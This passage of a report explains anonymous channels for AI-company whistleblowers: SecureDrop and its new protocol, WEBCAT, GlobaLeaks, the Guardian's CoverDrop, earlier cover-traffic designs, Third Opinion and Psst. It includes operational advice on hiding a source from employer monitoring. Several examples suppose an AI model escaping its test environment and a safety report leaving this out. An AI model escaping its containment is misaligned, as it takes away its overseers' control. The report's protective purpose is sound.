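which is about the number of random passwords with 15 letters and digits. The engineer should memorise the codename, because Tor Browser deletes its record of the session when it closes and nobody can reset a lost codename. Someone who finds it written down can read any replies the engineer hasn't deleted and write to the journalist in the engineer's place.

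The engineer can now type a message or upload a file. SecureDrop's *How To Submit* gives a limit of 500 MB per submission. That is more than enough for test results, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 4,000 uploads over a slow connection.

Tor protects the file on its way, but the server receives it in readable form. The server encrypts the file with the newsroom's public key before writing it to disk. The newsroom keeps the matching private key elsewhere, so a thief who takes the disk can't read old submissions. However, a readable copy may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours, according to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*. The software doesn't record internet addresses or browser details. It keeps the date and time of each source's newest message, replacing them when another arrives.

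In the original design, a journalist downloads the encrypted file and carries it on a USB stick to a second computer, the Secure Viewing Station, which holds the private key and never connects to the internet. Malware in the file therefore can't send out a signal that someone has opened it. The journalist can remove metadata there before printing or exporting anything. The newer SecureDrop Workstation uses a single laptop for both downloading and viewing. It runs Qubes OS, which divides the computer into isolated compartments, and opens submissions in compartments without internet access.

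Isolation on one laptop is harder to get right. The security firm X41 D-Sec tested the Workstation's new software in February 2026 and found four vulnerabilities. Its *SecureDrop Audit Final Report* (2026) describes a problem that could put files from different sources in the same compartment, so a malicious file from one source might have affected material from another. Freedom of the Press Foundation fixed the problem.

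A journalist who has a question leaves a reply on the server, and the engineer must return over Tor and enter the codename to read it. The table applies to an engineer who uses their own computer throughout.

| Step | What the local network or internet provider can learn | What the server receives | What the journalists learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the tips page in an ordinary browser | The site and the time | Nothing | Nothing, though the newspaper's web logs may hold the visitor's address |
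| Opening the ".onion" site | Tor use and its time | A visit without an internet address | Nothing |
| Getting a codename | Nothing new | The codename | Nothing |
| Uploading | Roughly how much data the engineer sent | The message and file in readable form | Nothing yet |
| A journalist opening the file | Nothing | A download request | The content, including any marks or inside knowledge in it |
| Collecting the reply | Another Tor session | The codename and the reply | That the source came back, if they answer |

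The newspaper owns the SecureDrop server, so nobody else normally has access to what sources send. Investigators who want that material also have to go to the newspaper, which can contest the order. By contrast, they can order an email provider to hand over a journalist's records without the journalist knowing.

### When Tor itself stands out

In December 2013 Eldo Kim, a Harvard student, emailed bomb threats to the university to get out of a final exam. He used Guerrilla Mail, a free anonymous email service, which he reached over Tor. According to the FBI affidavit quoted by Connecticut Public (2013), investigators learned that the sender had used Tor, and Harvard found that Kim had used it on the university's wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived. He confessed when the FBI and campus police interviewed him.

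In *Tor User Identified by FBI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) concluded from the criminal complaint that the FBI had obtained a list of Harvard's Tor users and gone through them one by one. "Tor didn't break; Kim did", he wrote of the suspect. Using a rare security tool makes someone a suspect.

The same method would work on an office network. Suppose 12 people knew about the failed safety test, and 1% of staff use Tor at work in any given week. If the engineer uploaded the report from the office and the employer knows which week, the chance that none of the other 11 used Tor that week is 0.99¹¹, or about 90%. The employer would probably find that only one of the 12 had used Tor, without learning what the engineer sent or to whom.

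The differences between Kim's case and the engineer's mostly favour the engineer. Harvard received the emails, so investigators knew to within minutes when the sender had been online. An AI developer may have to search months of network records, which helps the engineer, as it does with access logs. If each person's use of Tor is independent from week to week, the chance that none of the other 11 used it over 13 weeks falls to about 24%. The same few enthusiasts probably use Tor every week, so the true figure would be higher.

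The FBI also knew that the sender had used Tor. A newspaper that writes "according to documents submitted through SecureDrop" tells the employer that the source used Tor, and the newspaper loses nothing by leaving out the last three words.

Using Tor from a café keeps the connection out of the employer's records, though the employer may be able to obtain the café's. In 2024 the Guardian also advised sources whose browsing might be recorded to write down the ".onion" address and connect later or from another computer, because a visit to the tips page followed a minute later by Tor traffic would suggest that the source was using SecureDrop. A state that can watch large parts of the internet could match the timing and size of traffic at both ends of the connection, which might link a source to a particular newspaper's server. The *Threat Model* describes this as very difficult for someone who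 can watch only the source's network.

A designer of CoverDrop calls Tor "a huge red flag" in Session's *Interview with CoverDrop author Dan*. CoverDrop instead hides a source's messages among ordinary readers' traffic, and The Guardian later based its messaging tool on it.

### What a newsroom has to run

Keeping the server on the premises protects the source from secret legal orders, but each newsroom then has to look after its own machines. SecureDrop's documentation estimates $2,000 to $3,000 for two servers, a firewall and the other hardware. Staff time may be harder to find than money. Someone who knows Linux has to install and maintain the system, setting aside at least a week for setup and testing, and journalists need about a day of training to use it well.

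A newsroom may also let the software become outdated. In *reSecure Drop protocol*, the software developer Ayende found TechCrunch's server running version 2.5.2 when the current version was 2.8.0, and assumed that newsrooms set up these servers and never maintain them. One outdated server is weak evidence for that, and the servers install operating-system security updates every night. Freedom of the Press Foundation also reports that most of the major upgrades in 2025 required no manual work. Responding to a serious flaw can still take a lot of work. After learning of a vulnerability, The Intercept once shut down its servers, bought new hardware, generated new keys and had to publish a new ".onion" address, although it thought a break-in highly unlikely.

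Checking for submissions takes time too. All of a newsroom's journalists share one inbox, and the documentation recommends giving one to three of them the job of checking it. With the two-computer arrangement, they have to start a special operating system, log in over Tor, carry the files to the second computer and decrypt them. The files are often junk, since anyone can submit anything. If a journalist has a question, the source won't see it until they next log in. An engineer's warning that a developer is about to release a dangerous model could easily go unread until after the release.

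The source and journalist can shorten this delay by agreeing on times to check the inbox. But regular visits give an observer a pattern to look for, so it helps to make each one from a different place.

### Trusting the server

SecureDrop does not yet have end-to-end encryption. An intruder who controls the server can't decrypt files the server has already encrypted, but can copy every new submission before it is encrypted. The intruder can also collect codenames as sources log in and use them to read replies and impersonate the sources. None of this would reveal a source's internet address, but the submission itself might identify them.

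A source can close part of this gap by encrypting a file with the newsroom's public key before uploading it. *SecureDrop review*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes SecureDrop for leaving this step optional, along with the use of Tails, an operating system that leaves no traces on the computer. Requiring both would protect sources who managed to follow the instructions but might drive away the others.

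SecureDrop only partly provides the "verifiably anonymous process" that the Right to Warn letter asked for. Its code is public, and outside firms have checked it several times. 7ASecurity's *SecureDrop Security Audit* (2024) led to three fixes, none for a severe flaw. But a source can't check that a particular newspaper's server is running the public code unaltered.

### The SecureDrop Protocol

*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement that would encrypt messages on the source's device, so that the server never has a readable copy. The researchers, from Freedom of the Press Foundation and ETH Zurich, want newsrooms to be able to rent a server from a cloud company instead of keeping one in the office. A court could then order the cloud company to hand over everything on the server, so the server has to hold as little as possible.

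Signal has excellent end-to-end encryption, and one of SecureDrop's engineers built a prototype that used it. Myers explains that it didn't suit SecureDrop because Signal keeps a set of changing keys on each user's device. SecureDrop is supposed to leave nothing behind on a source's computer. The source has only a passphrase, and everything else has to come from that or from the server.

The developers considered storing each source's encrypted keys on the server. This would work for an app with millions of users, but a newspaper may hear from only one or two sources a day. Anyone watching the server would notice a new encrypted file and could guess that the newspaper had a new source. The new protocol therefore has no accounts.

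Without accounts, the server needs another way to deliver replies. It could let every visitor download all the encrypted messages and try to decrypt each one, since only a message's intended recipient could decrypt it. But then anybody could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could copy them every day and wait for a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

The protocol has the server send out clues instead. In Myers's example, every visitor gets 500, however many messages are waiting. Only a source with a reply waiting can decrypt one of the clues, which contains what they need to download that reply. The server makes new clues for each request, so comparing Monday's with Tuesday's doesn't reveal whether a message has arrived.

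Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two people to agree on a shared secret over a channel others can read, can produce a clue of this kind. A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The source has a secret number, 6, and calculates 5⁶ = 8. The source sends the 8 to the journalist inside the first encrypted message.
2. To reply, the journalist picks a random number, 15, and calculates 5¹⁵ = 19 and 8¹⁵ = 2. The journalist gives the server the encrypted reply with the 19 and the 2 attached.
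3. When a visitor asks for clues, the server picks a new random number, 4, and calculates 19⁴ = 3 and 2⁴ = 16. It encrypts the reply's location using 16 as the key, and sends the visitor the result along with the 3.
4. The source calculates 3⁶ = 16, which is the key, and decrypts the location. A visitor whose secret was 7 would get 3⁷ = 2 and could decrypt nothing.

This works because the order of the powers doesn't matter, so the source and the server both get 5 raised to the power 6 × 15 × 4. The server never handles the source's 6 or 8, so it can deliver the reply without knowing whose it is. With a modulus of 23, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

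The protocol wastes some work, since a source who logs in has to try up to 500 decryptions even when nobody has written. Berra and colleagues measured the protocol's speed and judged it practical in a web browser. The fixed number of clues could also limit a busy newspaper, though at two messages a day, 500 places would take 250 days to fill even if nobody deleted anything.

### What the researchers proved

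Berra and colleagues analysed the protocol in two ways. The first uses Tamarin, a program that assumes the encryption can't be broken and examines what an attacker could achieve by intercepting, replaying or forging messages. This finds design mistakes, such as a step where an attacker could substitute their own key. The second uses what cryptographers call games. For example, an attacker might have to guess which of two sources a message was for. A proof then shows that anyone who could do this much better than chance could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible.

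The protocol combines conventional and quantum-resistant encryption, so an attacker who stores messages today should have to break both to read them later. It also makes messages deniable, so neither a journalist nor someone who seizes the journalist's computer can use the cryptography to prove to others that a particular source wrote a message. That may not help much in practice, because an employer deciding whom to dismiss doesn't need mathematical proof and may find the content convincing enough.

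The analysis found flaws before anyone deployed the protocol. In 2024 the ETH researchers reported several in a draft, according to Ecosyste.ms' *freedomofpress/securedrop-protocol issues and pull requests*. In one, a dishonest server could give a source a list of journalists' keys that left some journalists out. If only one source got the shorter list, messages encrypted only for the journalists on it could reveal which source had sent them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security analysis of SecureDrop Protocol presented at IETF 124* reported in 2025 that the team had since improved the design.

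A proof about a protocol covers only the messages the protocol exchanges. It can't rule out malware on the source's computer or a programming mistake in the software. The employer's network would still show that somebody used Tor, and any canary trap in the document would still reach the recipient. The proof also holds only if the source's browser is running the real program, which the browser gets from the server that the source is trying not to trust.

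### Checking the code with WEBCAT

When someone opens a web page, the browser automatically downloads and runs the page's code. HTTPS, the encryption behind the padlock in the address bar, prevents anyone from changing the code on the way, but it can't show whether the server sent the right code. A compromised server could send one visitor a page that encrypts a message properly but also sends a readable copy to the attacker, while sending everyone else the correct page.

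This is partly why SecureDrop now asks sources to turn off JavaScript, which web pages use to run code in the browser. Without JavaScript a page can do much less harm, but it also can't encrypt anything on the source's device.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* describes a tool of the same name meant to solve this problem. A website's developers publish a signed list of what its code should contain, and a public log records the list. When someone visits the site, a browser extension checks the code against the list before any of it runs, and blocks the page if they don't match. This lets the extension detect when a compromised server sends altered code, even if it targets only one visitor.

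WEBCAT's extension will accept a harmful version of the code if the developers sign it, perhaps under government pressure. But the public log will record that version, and every visitor will get the same one, which makes a secret attack on a single source much harder. Sources would also have to turn JavaScript back on, which would give an attacker more ways to exploit browser flaws.

The Firefox extension is still an early test version. In mid-2026 it had 32 users, and Freedom of the Press Foundation warned on the download page that it "might not yet provide the intended security guarantees". The new SecureDrop depends on this extension, or on a similar feature that browser makers might build in.

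A source who uses SecureDrop today is therefore probably using the older design, in which the server receives everything in readable form. Newsrooms have been able to use the Workstation outside the pilot programme since 2024. Berra and colleagues wrote that work to build the new protocol into SecureDrop would begin in 2026, and getting it running in 60 newsrooms will take longer.

### GlobaLeaks

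The main alternative to SecureDrop is GlobaLeaks, which is also free and open source. According to GIJN's *The Rise of Digital Whistleblowing Platforms*, its developer is the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights, an Italian organisation, and the two systems are the standard choices for whistleblowing platforms. Any organisation can install GlobaLeaks, and journalists, companies and public authorities all use it. An AI developer could therefore use it for internal reports, and a regulator could use it too.

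GlobaLeaks is more flexible than SecureDrop. Some whistleblowing platforms let a source choose which of several news organisations receives a report, whereas each SecureDrop server belongs to one organisation. A GlobaLeaks operator can also run the site as an ordinary website, which is easier for sources who have never used Tor.

The flexibility of GlobaLeaks makes its protection depend on the operator's choices. SecureDrop accepts sources only through Tor. On a GlobaLeaks site that works in any browser, a source who doesn't use Tor reveals their internet address to the server and the name of the site to the network they are on. If a hosting company runs the server, a court order can go to that company. The operator also writes the questions, and a form that asks for the source's department, job title and start date could narrow a workforce of 4,000 to one person without an investigator checking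 any logs.

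## The Guardian's Secure Messaging: hiding a message among readers' traffic

SecureDrop can protect a source who has heard of it, installs Tor Browser and follows the instructions, but many sources have already contacted a journalist by then. In September 2019, researchers from Cambridge held two workshops in London with British news organisations. Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022), in *CoverDrop*, concluded from the workshops that the first contact was the weak point. Sources first wrote by insecure means and moved to a safer channel later, when the first message might already have exposed them. Anyone watching can also infer from the sudden increase in secrecy that the conversation has become important.

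The researchers also looked at the contact pages of 24 news outlets. Only twelve offered an encrypted way to contact them, and only three of those linked to it from the home page. Journalists at the workshops said a SecureDrop message took about a day to deal with, and that some anxious sources gave up while waiting.

The researchers put the secure channel inside a newspaper's own app. Their system, CoverDrop, relies on cover traffic, meaning dummy messages that look like real ones. Every copy of the app sends dummies, so a phone that sends a real message looks like any other reader's. The Guardian first deployed the system in April 2025 for its Secure Messaging feature, and *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes that version.

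### How a message travels

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to tell the Guardian about a failed safety test. They open the app, find Secure Messaging in the main menu, choose a journalist or a desk, and type a message. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for a little over 800 characters, or about 130 words. It encrypts it so that only the journalist can read it, then adds a second layer of encryption that only a computer called the CoverNode can remove. The encrypted message is about 800 bytes long, the same length as every dummy message.

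Nothing leaves the phone yet. The app keeps a queue of eight outgoing messages, and the engineer's message replaces the first dummy in it. After the engineer leaves the app, it waits a random time, typically averaging ten minutes, and then sends the first two messages in the queue. It does the same for every reader, including those who have never opened Secure Messaging.

The 2022 design had each phone send one message an hour, but this was unreliable because phones restrict apps' background activity to save power. Anyone watching the network can already see when a reader uses the app, so sending messages shortly afterwards reveals nothing new.

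The messages pass through rented cloud servers to the CoverNode, which is in a secure room at the Guardian. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It then publishes them in a batch, or "dead drop", with enough fresh dummies to keep every batch the same size. The journalist's app downloads every batch and tries to decrypt every message, but succeeds only with those meant for that journalist.

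In Hugenroth and colleagues' illustrative settings, which are not the Guardian's own, each batch holds 500 messages. The CoverNode publishes a batch when it has received 500,000 messages, or when an hour has passed and at least 100,000 have arrived. If five million people opened the app twice a day, the CoverNode would receive about 850,000 messages an hour, of which perhaps 100 would be real. The average wait at the CoverNode would be half an hour or less.

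Replies travel the same way in reverse. The engineer's message contains a public key that their app generated, and the journalist uses it to encrypt the reply. The CoverNode publishes replies in separate, smaller dead drops, with 20 messages each in the illustrative settings. Every reader's app downloads these alongside the news, but only the engineer's app can decrypt the reply.

The first message could therefore reach the journalist's app within about an hour. Replies are slower because the reader's app fetches new dead drops at most once every 24 hours. If a journalist has three questions, each depending on the previous answer, the exchange will take about three days. The journalists at the workshops wanted several messages a day in both directions.

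### What the mixing hides

If the CoverNode forwarded each real message as it came in, someone watching both sides could match an arrival with a departure. With batches, the observer sees at least 100,000 identical-looking messages go in and 500 come out, and can't tell whether any of the 500 are real.

An attacker might try to isolate one person's message with an n−1 attack, in which they fill a batch with their own messages until only one comes from somebody else, then look for the one they don't recognise. The CoverNode makes this harder by adding another layer of encryption to everything it publishes for journalists, so the attacker can't recognise their own messages in the output. The fixed batch size also hides how many real messages there were.

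The Guardian can limit how many messages it accepts from one internet address, which makes flooding the system harder. Hugenroth and colleagues say that for this to work, the servers should generally refuse connections through Tor. A source therefore probably can't have the protection of both systems at once.

### How large the crowd is

A network observer can tell who has used the app on a given day. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues therefore count only the app's daily users in the anonymity set, who may be far fewer than the people who have installed it. Even so, a national newspaper's app could give a source hundreds of thousands of people to hide among.

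An employer with a list of suspects looks at a much smaller group. If 12 people knew about the failed test and 5% of staff use the Guardian's app, there is a 57% chance that none of the engineer's 11 colleagues uses it. In that case, the employer might notice from the office Wi-Fi that only one of the 12 people's phones contacts the app's servers.

How much the employer learns from this depends on how likely the source is to have used the app to reach the newspaper. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 30% chance that the source used the app, and that a source who used another channel is no more likely than anyone else to have it. The probability that the app's one user is the source then rises from 8% to about 47%. If the employer knew that the source had used the app, and was sure that the source was one of the 12, it would know that this user was the source.

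This is still better than using Tor at the office, because nobody has to explain why they read a newspaper. But the app protects a long-standing reader better than someone who installs it the week before the story appears. It is safer for a new user to install it at home.

### The vault on the phone

Someone who seizes the engineer's phone will look for a record of the conversation. CoverDrop hides it in an encrypted vault, a file that every copy of the app creates when it first starts. Most readers' vaults are empty and have a random passphrase that nobody knows. When someone starts a conversation, the app puts their keys and messages in the vault and gives them a new passphrase to memorise. The vault's size never changes, and the app updates the file's date every time it starts, so a used vault looks just like an unused one.

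The queue of outgoing messages doesn't expose the engineer either, because it always contains eight messages and nobody can tell the real ones from the dummies without opening the vault.

If an investigator demands the passphrase, the engineer can say that they have never used the feature. This is true of most readers, who couldn't open their vaults if asked. After a wrong passphrase, the app shows the same error on every phone, with a note that a failed attempt doesn't mean anyone has used Secure Messaging.

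On iPhones, and on the roughly half of Android phones that have a suitable security chip, the passphrase is three words from a list of 7,776. The number of possibilities is

7,776³ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹¹

which would not be enough if an investigator could copy the vault to a set of fast computers. The app therefore makes the key depend on a secret that never leaves the phone's chip, and makes each guess take about a second. Trying every passphrase would take more than 14,000 years. Phones without the chip use five words instead. Hugenroth and colleagues estimate that trying all of those would take about 2,200 years, even for someone with a thousand terabytes of computer memory.

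This protection works only if the investigator sees the phone's storage just once. Someone who copies it in March and again in April can compare the copies and see that the vault's contents have changed. The designers expect owners to notice if somebody takes their phone, and then to reset it completely. The vault also gives no protection if someone grabs the phone while the conversation is open. Messages disappear after two weeks, which limits how much there is to find.

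### What the design assumes

The white paper's imagined opponent is much stronger than most employers. It can watch all public internet traffic, read everything on the Guardian's cloud servers and confiscate a suspect's phone. It can also seize the CoverNode, but only once the machine is off.

CoverDrop offers little protection on a phone that spyware such as Pegasus has taken over, because the spyware can record the screen. Using a phone that an employer manages would also be unwise, though the threat model doesn't mention such phones. Management software may show the employer which apps are installed. The employer could also ask for the phone back twice for routine updates and copy the vault each time without arousing suspicion.

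Sources also have to trust the Guardian. CoverDrop's app connects directly to the newspaper's servers, whereas SecureDrop uses Tor. Anyone who has both the CoverNode's keys and a record of the traffic can work out which phones sent real messages, but can't read the messages, because they are also encrypted for the journalist. The CoverNode's message keys last for two weeks, so an attacker or a court would have to obtain the ones in use when the messages were sent.

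Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues proposed passing messages through CoverNodes at several newspapers, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. The Guardian has left this for future work.

### The security test and other newspapers

Six auditors tested CoverDrop in January and February 2024, before the public launch. According to 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report*, they found 33 issues, none of high or critical severity. Seven were vulnerabilities, all of medium severity, and the rest were recommendations for strengthening the system.

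Some of the vulnerabilities could have exposed a source if someone else got hold of their phone. If a user switched to another app with their messages open, the Android version never required the passphrase again, while the iPhone version required it after about five minutes. The Android app also kept the passphrase in the phone's memory, where malicious software might have found it. On the server, the auditors found journalists' names and phone numbers in an unencrypted database.

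The developers fixed all seven vulnerabilities, and 7ASecurity confirmed the fixes. The developers postponed a few of the other recommendations and declined one about how they compiled the Android app.

The test covered sample apps meant for other newspapers to adapt, not the Guardian's own apps. The program that journalists now use to read messages didn't exist yet, so the auditors examined a temporary system that forwarded messages to groups on Signal. They found that a source couldn't tell which member of the group was writing, so an intruder could have posed as the journalist. The developers fixed that too, but the test can't show whether the later program has flaws. 7ASecurity also recommended more tests of anonymity and deniability, which are the main reasons to use CoverDrop.

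The code is open source, and any newspaper with an app can use it, but a small newspaper would have trouble producing enough cover traffic. If 20,000 people opened its app twice a day, they would send 80,000 messages a day, so the CoverNode would need more than a day to collect the 100,000 in the illustrative settings. The newspaper could publish smaller batches sooner, but this would hide its sources in a smaller crowd. It could also share CoverNodes with larger newspapers. Nobody outside a newspaper can count the system's users, since real messages look like dummies.

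### Whose traffic to borrow

Earlier designs also hid sources in other people's traffic. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) proposed an advertising network called AdLeaks. Each of its ads would contain a script that encrypts a zero and sends it to AdLeaks. A source would install an altered browser that sends an encrypted piece of a document instead, and an observer couldn't tell the difference.

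AdLeaks would receive far too many messages to decrypt one by one, so it uses a kind of encryption that lets its servers add up the hidden numbers first. If one source sends a 7 and everyone else in the group sends a zero, the sum is 7 and the piece survives. If two sources send a 7 and a 5, the sum is 12 and AdLeaks loses both pieces. With 768 sums and 82 pieces a second, the chance that a particular piece survives is

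(1 − 1/768)⁸¹ ≈ 90%

and the source's software sends enough extra pieces to make up for the losses.

Everyone who saw the ads would provide cover traffic, whether or not they wanted to. Roth and colleagues estimated that each person's browser would send 50 messages a day, using about 220 KB of data. Each encryption took at least 7.5 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, which adds up to more than six minutes of processor time a day. The servers for 138 million users would cost $579 a day. A source would need about three weeks to send a 2 MB file and couldn't receive a reply.

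Getting the altered browser could also expose the source. The researchers suggested distributing it on discs that came with magazines, or printing T-shirts with a short program for extracting it.

*Express* (Eskandarian, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) divides trust between two servers, which two newspapers could run. Journalists have mailboxes on the system, and neither server can tell which mailbox a source is writing to unless the two cooperate. In a simple version, a source who wants to put the number 5 in the second of three mailboxes sends the list (3, 8, 6) to one server and (−3, −3, −6) to the other. Each list looks random, but together they add up to (0, 5, 0). Express compresses the lists, so the sender's workload doesn't grow with the number of users.

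The servers can still identify who is sending something, so Express needs cover traffic as well. This would come from visitors to a news site who agreed to let their browsers send dummy messages. The source also needs the address of the journalist's mailbox, which the journalist might share in person, so Express doesn't solve the problem of first contact.

| | AdLeaks | Express | CoverDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
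| Who supplies the cover | Anyone who sees the ads | Visitors to a news site who opt in | Everyone who uses the newspaper's app |
| Cost to them | About 220 KB and several minutes of processor time a day | About 5 KB and 20 milliseconds per message | Up to about 500 KB of downloads a day and a few tiny uploads |
| What the source needs first | An altered browser | A mailbox address from the journalist | The app |
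| What the source can send | Files, over several weeks | Messages, tested up to 32 KB | About 800 characters at a time |
| Replies | No | Possible | Yes |

CoverDrop's readers don't volunteer either, but the daily burden on them is about the same as loading one news story with pictures. In return, the source doesn't need special software or an earlier meeting.

### What it offers someone at an AI developer

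Secure Messaging suits an engineer who has never spoken to a journalist and wants to find out whether one is interested. Staff who handle tips told the designers that first messages are often too vague, such as "I know about a major corruption story", so the app asks for context and shows examples. One message is easily long enough for the engineer to write that they test AI models, that one escaped its test environment in the spring, and that the published safety report leaves this out.

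A full account is harder to send. A thousand words would take about eight messages, which would fill the queue, and the engineer would have to open and leave the app four times to send them all. Opening the app much more often than usual would speed this up, but an observer could see the change.

CoverDrop doesn't accept files. If it did, a 1 MB file of test results would take about 2,000 messages, or well over a year at four a day. The same limit rules out sending a large model's weights. For documents, the journalist can direct the engineer to the post or to SecureDrop. The engineer may then need Tor, but by then someone experienced can advise them on where and how to use it.

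The journalist will also want to know whether the engineer works at the company. Guardian journalists told the designers that sources rarely stay completely anonymous to them as an investigation proceeds, because the journalists have to check the sources' claims. An engineer who starts out anonymous should therefore expect the journalist to learn their identity and keep it confidential.

The crowd of readers hides only the act of writing to the newspaper, not what the message shows its author knew.

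## Third Opinion and Psst: services for AI employees

Two small nonprofits help AI employees who have not yet decided to contact a journalist through SecureDrop or the Guardian's Secure Messaging. An engineer who has just seen a worrying test result, for example, may be unsure whether it is dangerous or whether anyone else at the company is worried. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs Third Opinion, which puts an employee's question to outside experts. Psst stores an employee's report until a colleague submits a similar one, or puts the employee in touch with a lawyer straight away.

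Koch, a co-founder of AIWI, and Amber Scorah, a co-founder of Psst, are also campaigners. They co-wrote the commentary defending the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

### Asking without naming the company

AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion from Berlin in December 2024. In its launch announcement, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), OAISIS warned that approaching experts directly can be unsafe. The OpenAI dismissals have probably made doing so look even riskier.

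AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process through a fictional employee, Tom, whose company doesn't publish its models' test results. Tom wants to know whether this is acceptable without revealing that his company does it.

1. Tom opens AIWI's form over Tor on his own computer and asks whether his lab should publish its results. The form gives him login details. AIWI has no address for him, so he has to keep checking for a reply.
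2. AIWI's staff talk to him through anonymous calling software, with his camera off. Together they make the question more general: what should decide whether a developer publishes its test results, and what have leading developers done?
3. Tom suggests two independent researchers and AIWI suggests a third. Each must accept confidentiality terms before seeing the question.
4. AIWI collects the answers over about three weeks and passes them on, along with any follow-up questions.
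5. Tom decides what to do next. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

In the example, Tom uses the answers to persuade his team to change its policy. His employer benefits too, because nothing has leaked. AIWI points out that developers also have an interest in avoiding false alarms. It tells experts never to advise anyone to break a contract.

### What AIWI and the experts can learn

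The form runs on GlobaLeaks, which AIWI hosts on its own server in Germany. Because the form works only over Tor, AIWI doesn't receive the asker's internet address, but its staff read the question and hear the asker's voice during the call. They ask what type of organisation the asker works for, but not which one.

A court could order AIWI to hand over conversations it hasn't yet deleted. AIWI warns people who want help finding a lawyer that their conversation with its staff is not legally privileged and could be disclosed in later proceedings. Its main protection is to avoid receiving confidential information. It tells people submitting questions to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and trying to work out who sent it. It also suggests they rewrite the question with an AI model running on their own computer to hide their writing style.

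Some questions are much easier to disguise than others. One of AIWI's example questions is what kind of non-disparagement agreement would be unusual or illegal, which a lawyer can answer from public information. But an engineer might ask how serious it is for a safety report to omit a model's escape from its test environment. If experts have heard rumours of an escape at only one developer, they can guess the company. If the engineer doesn't mention the escape, the question is only about what safety reports should contain, and the experts will probably answer that it depends on the incident.

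The question could also reach someone with ties to the asker's employer. AIWI looks for experts with no meaningful involvement in any organisation related to the asker's, but it can't check for such ties if it doesn't know who the employer is. If the asker says only "a large AI developer", AIWI would have to exclude everyone with ties to any large AI developer, which in a small field might rule out most of the people who understand the question.

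The asker can help screen experts for conflicts of interest, because they know which company to avoid. AIWI doesn't name the experts by default, but an asker can insist on knowing each expert's name before the question is sent, and anyone worried about conflicts should probably do so. Rejecting three experts who all advise the same developer would give AIWI a strong hint about where the asker works, but that is better than the employer getting a hint about who asked.

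The confidentiality terms forbid experts from sharing the question or saying that it came through Third Opinion. Experts may still use it to inform their own research, since AIWI expects that they were already working on the subject. An expert who starts asking several developers about unreported escapes could alert the developer concerned without breaking the terms.

### Psst's safe as it works today

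Scorah founded Psst in September 2024 with Rebecca Petras, a former journalist, and Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer. Its "safe" opened on 20 January 2025 to employees of technology companies and governments. A depositor types an account into a web page, can tag it with their organisation, department and type of concern, and chooses one of three options, which Psst still offered in August 2026:

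- Ask for a lawyer immediately.
- Hear from a lawyer only if somebody else deposits a matching concern.
- Store a dated record privately, in case it is useful later.

According to Psst, the depositor's browser encrypts the account, and only the legal team has the key. The company's name and the area of work stay unencrypted so the lawyers can look for matches. When two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together.

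Someone who stole the database could therefore read the labels but not the accounts, and the labels alone could do harm. If a label gives a developer's name and "evaluations", and that developer's evaluations team has 40 people, the thief knows that one of the 40 is probably worried about something.

Psst's lawyers can decrypt any deposit at any time, so depositors rely on the lawyers' promise not to. TIME noted at the launch that an opponent could sue Psst for the key. Psst says it would fight such a suit in court.

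The safe encrypts deposits in the browser with JavaScript, so depositors also have to trust the web server. WEBCAT is meant to fix this weakness for SecureDrop. Psst recommends Tor but doesn't require it. It built the safe on Hush Line, a tip-line program that carries messages only one way. Depositors who want a lawyer to contact them must therefore leave an address, which can be a new email account that doesn't identify them.

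### The Harvard design

In December 2025 Psst was still matching deposits by hand, but said the next version of the safe would use an algorithm. Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab have built prototypes for it. One of the engineers, Trapp, describes a matching system called the Rendezvous Protocol, which is meant to stop everyone, including Psst, from reading a deposit before there is a match.

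The depositor's device encrypts the account with the public key of the recipient, such as Psst, then splits the encrypted text into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. The servers can read a label such as "Company Y, Fraud" but not the account. Once enough deposits with the same label have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient, whose computer reassembles and decrypts the text.

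Trapp says that the splitting takes its inspiration from secret-sharing schemes. In a simple one, the secret is the number 7, and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. The device picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates points on the line

y = 7 + 4x

The first server gets the value at x = 1, which is 11. The second gets 15 and the third 19. A line from any starting value can pass through a single point, so one server's value isn't enough to work out that the secret is 7. Two servers' values determine the line, which starts at 7, so the secret can be recovered even if the third server withholds its value. Real schemes use remainders, as in the SecureDrop example, so that a single point reveals nothing.

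Under this design, Psst would hold the key and the servers would hold the encrypted text, so neither could read a deposit alone. A court that wanted to read an unmatched deposit would need orders against Psst and several server operators, which might be in different countries. The lab also tried running the matching inside a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect, although this requires trusting chip makers whose products have had security flaws.

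Servers that can't read the deposits can match them only by label, such as the Applied Social Media Lab's example, "AI safety". At an AI developer, that label could cover a hidden test failure, a stolen model and a neglected security team, so people with unrelated concerns would match. Two people who saw the same failure might not match if one chose "fraud" because the company had misled investors. A lawyer who compares deposits by hand can at least reject false matches. Gibson told TIME that she had sketched a version in which a closed language model does the matching. This might handle both problems, but the model would need to read the deposits.

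### Why wait for a colleague?

Matching is meant to help with what GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* calls the "first-mover" problem. Several employees may share a concern, but the first to speak takes most of the risk, and if nobody follows, the employer has one person to blame. Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 Uber records, admitted he waited many months for a colleague to go first.

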